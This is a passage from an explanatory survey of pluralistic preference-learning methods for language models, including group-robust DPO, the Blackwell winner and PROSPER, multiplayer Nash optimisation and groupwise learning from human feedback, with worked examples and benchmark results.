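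Another 2024 method, from *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues), puts the group label in the prompt and minimises the largest DPO loss of any group. After each training example, it raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, so groups with high cumulative losses gain influence over later updates. The weights and the policy form a two-player game, which has an equilibrium if, for example, only the network's last layer is trained and the reference policy is uniform. The method is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, a more widely used algorithm also abbreviated to GRPO.

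Because the model receives the label, it can answer each group differently. The groups compete for one network's capacity but do not have to agree on a response. In tests on survey data from different countries, the method reduced the loss of the worst-served groups and the differences between groups. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance.

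A group can have a high loss even when no policy could serve it better. If a group's members split evenly on every pair, no policy can bring the group's DPO loss below log 2 ≈ 0.693. The largest loss is then at least 0.693, so a second group with perfectly consistent preferences could also have a loss of 0.693, the same as guessing, without making the objective any worse. Brodkey and colleagues make the general point that the method limits the largest loss but not how far each group is from its own best result.

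Later work does not focus only on the worst-off group. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) review methods that use bargaining rules or let a developer adjust the trade-off between objectives. They note that the results depend heavily on how welfare is measured. They also review games in which the groups are players and may misreport their preferences to influence the model. Brenden Latham and Mehrdad Moharrami's approach maximises average welfare for a target population while guaranteeing protected groups a minimum.

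### The Blackwell winner

Preferences can also conflict because people judge responses by several criteria. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) imagine two driving policies for an autonomous car, A for comfort and B for speed. 60% of people prefer A to B, yet a majority prefers a random mixture of the two to either one. This cannot happen in the ordinary preference game, where an even mixture would win only 45% of comparisons with A, the average of A's 50% against itself and B's 40% against A. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that people dislike A's slowness and B's discomfort, but find the mixture acceptable in both speed and comfort.

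They therefore collect a separate preference for each criterion. The developer specifies a target set of acceptable win-rate combinations, such as at least 40% on both comfort and speed. The Blackwell winner is the policy whose win rates stay closest to this set against the worst possible rival. It is named after David Blackwell, who studied games with several simultaneous payoffs in 1956. With one criterion and a target of at least 50%, the Blackwell winner is the ordinary equilibrium policy. In a user study of simulated driving, people's overall preferences favoured the Blackwell winner over the ordinary equilibrium.

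The version that researchers have since applied to language models maximises the lowest win rate on any criterion against any rival:

max_π min_k min_π′ P_k(π ≻ π′),

where P_k is the preference function for criterion k. A developer could also treat each group of annotators as a criterion, and the objective would then protect the group with the lowest win rate.

### Why the order of play matters

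With several criteria, the minimax theorem no longer applies. Suppose A always beats B on comfort and B always beats A on speed. If the policy gives A with probability a and the rival gives A with probability b, the policy's win rate is 1/2 + (a − b)/2 on comfort and 1/2 − (a − b)/2 on speed. The lower of the two is therefore 1/2 − |a − b|/2.

| Policy | Rival | Win rate on comfort | Win rate on speed | Lower of the two |
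|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | Always A | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Half A, half B | Always B | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Half A, half B | Half A, half B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always A | Always B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the policy commits first, its best choice is the even mixture, which guarantees 25%. If the rival commits first, the policy can copy it and get 50%. In an ordinary constant-sum game, these two values would be equal.

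The difference arises because mixing weakens the rival. A rival that always gives A, or always gives B, limits the even-mixture policy to a 25% win rate on one criterion. If the rival mixes A and B evenly, its strengths and weaknesses cancel out, and the policy's lower win rate rises to 50%. The minimax theorem requires a mixed reply to give the average of its parts' results, which here would be 25%.

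Plain self-play fails for the same reason. The best reply to any rival policy is an exact copy of it, because any difference lowers the win rate on one criterion. Every policy is therefore a best reply to itself, even one that always gives A, so self-play does not tend to move towards the even mixture.

### PROSPER step by step

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues avoid training a rival by adding a KL penalty that applies only to the rival. They call the resulting solution the maximum entropy Blackwell winner and their algorithm PROSPER. Each round has four steps:

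1. For each criterion k, calculate the rival that does best against the current policy π. With the penalty, it has a closed form: π′(y′) ∝ π_ref(y′) · exp(−P_k(π ≻ y′) / τ). This gives more weight to responses that often beat the policy.
2. Calculate the policy's value on each criterion, V_k(π) = −τ log E_{y′∼π_ref}[exp(−P_k(π ≻ y′) / τ)], and select the lowest. The criterion can differ from prompt to prompt.
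3. For each sampled response z, let g(z) be its win rate on this criterion against the rival from step 1.
4. Train the policy by least squares so that, for each pair of responses, the change in their log-odds equals η · (g(z) − g(z′)).

In the driving example, suppose τ = 0.1, the reference policy gives A and B equally often, and the current policy gives A 80% of the time. The current policy's value is 0.47 on comfort and 0.17 on speed, so speed is the criterion to improve. Against the rival, which gives B more than 99% of the time, A wins about 0.3% of comparisons on speed and B wins about 50.3%, so the update makes B more likely. The policy value is highest when the policy gives A and B equally often.

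The rival consists only of weights on responses sampled from the reference policy, so it does not require a second network. In the experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues sample only two such responses per prompt for this calculation, so the rival can only shift weight between them.

Once the rival and the criterion have been solved for, the remaining problem has a single player and is concave, so the convergence proof does not need the minimax theorem and gradient steps cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum. After T rounds, at least one policy seen in training has a value within the order of √(1/T) + √(Cε) of the best possible. Here ε is the average squared error of the regression in step 4, and C is the largest ratio of an optimal policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. If the optimal policy makes each token of a 200-token response 10% more likely, C is at least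 190 million, and the guarantee is informative only if the regression is almost perfect.

### Results against checklist-based training

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on real user prompts, each with its own checklist written by a language model. The judge, the larger Qwen3-14B, compared pairs of responses on each item. The main baseline, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), scores each response separately on every item and combines the scores into one reward, with weights set by another language model. Two simplified versions of PROSPER test its components. In one, the judge gives a single verdict on the whole checklist, and in the other, the reference policy serves as a fixed opponent. GPT-5-mini judged the benchmark responses.

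| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-corrected | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 44.2% | 37.1% | 25.3% |
| RLCF | 42.5% | 43.9% | 41.4% | 17.2% |
| PROSPER, single verdict | 44.2% | 42.0% | 55.3% | 38.2% |
| PROSPER, fixed rival | 47.6% | 45.5% | 51.2% | 33.6% |
| PROSPER | 49.2% | 46.1% | 55.4% | 37.6% |

PROSPER clearly beats RLCF, but the gap does not isolate the value of keeping criteria apart, because RLCF also scores responses one at a time while PROSPER compares them directly. The single-verdict version of PROSPER is a better test because it pools the checklist and keeps the rest of the method. It does as well as full PROSPER on AlpacaEval and is 4 to 5 points behind on Arena-Hard. Under the judge used for training, full PROSPER won about two thirds of comparisons with RLCF and three quarters of those with the original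 model. Average scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following fell slightly, from 72.6% to 71.7%.

The criteria in this experiment were checklist items judged by a single AI model, so the results do not show how the method handles conflict between people. To protect groups of people, a developer would need comparisons from each group. The worst-case objection also applies here, because PROSPER may concentrate on a checklist item that is trivial but hard to satisfy, at the expense of more important items. People could prevent this by setting weights, but they would then have to decide how much each criterion matters, which the worst-case rule was supposed to avoid.

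### Many opponents and one preference function

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the preference game to n players, arguing that a single opponent cannot represent a varied population. Their method, MNPO, updates each policy by taking the geometric average of its n − 1 opponents' policies and reweighting each response according to its average win rate against them.

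But having more opponents does not tell the algorithm anything more about the annotators. When all players share one preference function, the average win rate against several policies equals the win rate against a single policy that picks one of them at random:

(1/(n − 1)) · Σ_j P(y ≻ π_j) = P(y ≻ π̄), where π̄ is the average of the opponents.

If all players also start from the same policy and update together, their policies stay identical, and the update is the same as in plain self-play for any number of players. Adding players therefore does not help a group whose preferences are outvoted in the pooled preference function.

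The practical version of MNPO uses earlier versions of the model as opponents. This can make training more stable, much as averaging past policies does, and it needs only one reward or preference model. Wu and colleagues also describe a heterogeneous version, which trains a separate policy on each of three reward models, with each policy's loss function depending on the other policies. This game has no convergence guarantee, because one player's gain is no longer another's loss. The heterogeneous version also produces three models, so the developer has to decide which to deploy.

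Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations scored out of ten.

| Method | Reward model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | ArmoRM | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| INPO | ArmoRM | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
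| MNPO, past versions as opponents | ArmoRM | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |
| Heterogeneous MNPO | ArmoRM | 57.6% | 50.9% | 7.52 |
| Heterogeneous MNPO | Skywork | 56.0% | 50.3% | 7.40 |
| Heterogeneous MNPO | Athene | 59.6% | 51.2% | 7.07 |

MNPO's lead over INPO is small on AlpacaEval and larger on Arena-Hard. Adding the other two sources to the ArmoRM model raises two scores and lowers the third. More importantly, a single judge scored all the models. Nobody measured how well each policy satisfied the other reward models, so the results do not show that the method protects any particular source of preferences.

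### Serving each group its own responses

Methods that train one shared policy have to trade one group's satisfaction against another's. In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues proposed Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which can give different responses to different groups. They point out that services with user accounts already have information about their users, such as saved settings and instructions.

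Real user groups overlap, so the developer cannot simply solve a separate preference game for each group. A woman over 45 who works from home belongs to at least three groups but can receive only one policy. With ten groups, treating every combination of memberships as its own group would create up to 1,024 games, most with very little data.

GLHF instead keeps one specialist per group, which is a probability distribution over the possible responses. A user gets a weighted average of the specialists for that user's groups. The algorithm learns from one comparison per user:

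1. It shows the user two responses and records which one wins.
2. From the result, it estimates how well each response does against the policy this user currently gets.
3. It gives more weight to those of the user's specialists that seem to beat this policy, and less to those that seem to lose.
4. It shifts each of these specialists towards the responses that did well, within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy.

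The final policy averages all the policies from training, separately for each combination of memberships.

The guarantee is an equilibrium property for every named group at once. Within each group, no fixed rival policy that respects the KL limit can beat what the members receive by more than a small margin. If there are m possible responses and the group makes up a share p of T users, the margin is at most

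8√(x) + 8x, where x = (m − 1)H / (Tp).

H is the sum of the permitted KL divergence and some logarithmic terms. This bound assumes that one response in each comparison comes from the current policy and the other is drawn at random from the rest. Doubling the number of groups adds only about 1.4 to H, so naming more groups requires little extra data in itself, but small groups increase the total amount needed.

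The bound has large constants. With four responses, six groups and a KL limit of 0.5, it takes nearly a million users to guarantee with 95% confidence that no rival wins more than 55% of comparisons in a group that makes up 20% of users. A language model has so many possible responses that the bound would be uninformative.

With unlimited data, each group gets the same worst-case guarantee on its average satisfaction, relative to the best fixed policy for that group, as the whole population gets from the pooled equilibrium. Each guarantee is much better when the people it covers nearly agree.

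A guarantee that holds for every group may not hold for the whole population. Suppose three equally large sets of users all want A. One group contains the first and second sets, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives A only to the second set satisfies half of each group but only a third of all users. Brodkey and colleagues therefore suggest counting the whole population as one of the groups.

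### The coffee experiment

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the coffee ratings described earlier. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents and people who work from home. The researchers gave the algorithms one simulated comparison per person and measured satisfaction using ratings from people left out of training. The table compares each group with its own best fixed policy, and lower distortion is better.

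| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 |
| Each coffee equally often, no training | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone as the only group | 1.25 |
| Equilibrium of the pooled game | 1.28 |

The worst-served group received about 93% of its best possible average under GLHF and 78% under the pooled equilibrium. The method in the third row uses the same learning algorithm as GLHF but ignores group memberships, so most of the improvement comes from using the memberships. Average satisfaction across the whole population was also slightly higher under GLHF than under the pooled equilibrium.

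The second row shows that serving the coffees at random was better for the worst-served group than either pooled method, which learned one policy for everyone. Both pooled methods raised average satisfaction in the population but lowered it in several groups. Allowing the policies to move further from random choice made the pooled equilibrium worse for these groups and GLHF better for them.

However, GLHF's advantage over random choice was only 0.04, and the researchers picked several of the groups because their tastes differed from the majority's. They also did not compare GLHF with other methods that use group labels, such as group-robust preference optimisation. In the similar test described earlier, which used a language model's ratings, GLHF's distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for the pooled equilibrium and 1.74 for random choice. Neither experiment trained a language model. GLHF's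 final averaging step is easy with four coffees but hard to carry out with large networks.

GLHF protects only groups that are named in advance and whose members the system can recognise when they use it. A minority within a named group can still lose every time, just as it would in the pooled game. Proportional rules do not need group labels, but without labels they cannot direct a response to the users who want it.

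### One population under each objective

A small example shows how these objectives differ for the same users. Suppose 80% of users value response A at 1, B at 0 and a compromise, C, at 0.6. The other 20% value A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.6. In comparisons, everyone always chooses the response they value more. The results in the table assume that there are no KL penalties, that max-min training has access to the true values, and that each group is one criterion for the Blackwell winner.

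| Objective | Extra information needed | Response | Average value to the 80% | Average value to the 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled equilibrium, or MNPO with one preference model | None | A | 1 | 0 |
| Max-min training | Several comparisons per annotator, or group labels | C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Blackwell winner | A separate preference function for each group | Half A, half B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GLHF | Group labels in training and in use | A for the 80%, B for the 20% | 1 | 1 |

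The Blackwell winner never gives the compromise, C, although both groups would value it more than the even mixture. Against a rival that always gives A, C loses every comparison in the larger group, and the win rate does not reflect how narrow those losses are. Max-min training can find C because it uses the strength of preferences, but in practice it has to estimate that strength from comparisons, which often contain little information about it.

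GLHF appears to satisfy everyone only because the two groups do not need to share an answer. This is reasonable for questions of tone, detail or taste, but less suitable for questions of fact. If most members of a group prefer the answer that names Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president, GLHF will tend to give them that answer. GLHF also does not settle what a model should write in a public document that both groups will read, or whether the model should help one user with something that could harm another.

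*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whose judgements define success from how a model should respond when people disagree. Group labels help with the first question. On the second, a model can adapt to the user, present several reasonable views in one answer, or vary its answers in proportion to the views in the population. If everyone must receive the same answer, a developer with perfect group labels still has to choose between the majority's response, a compromise and a lottery.
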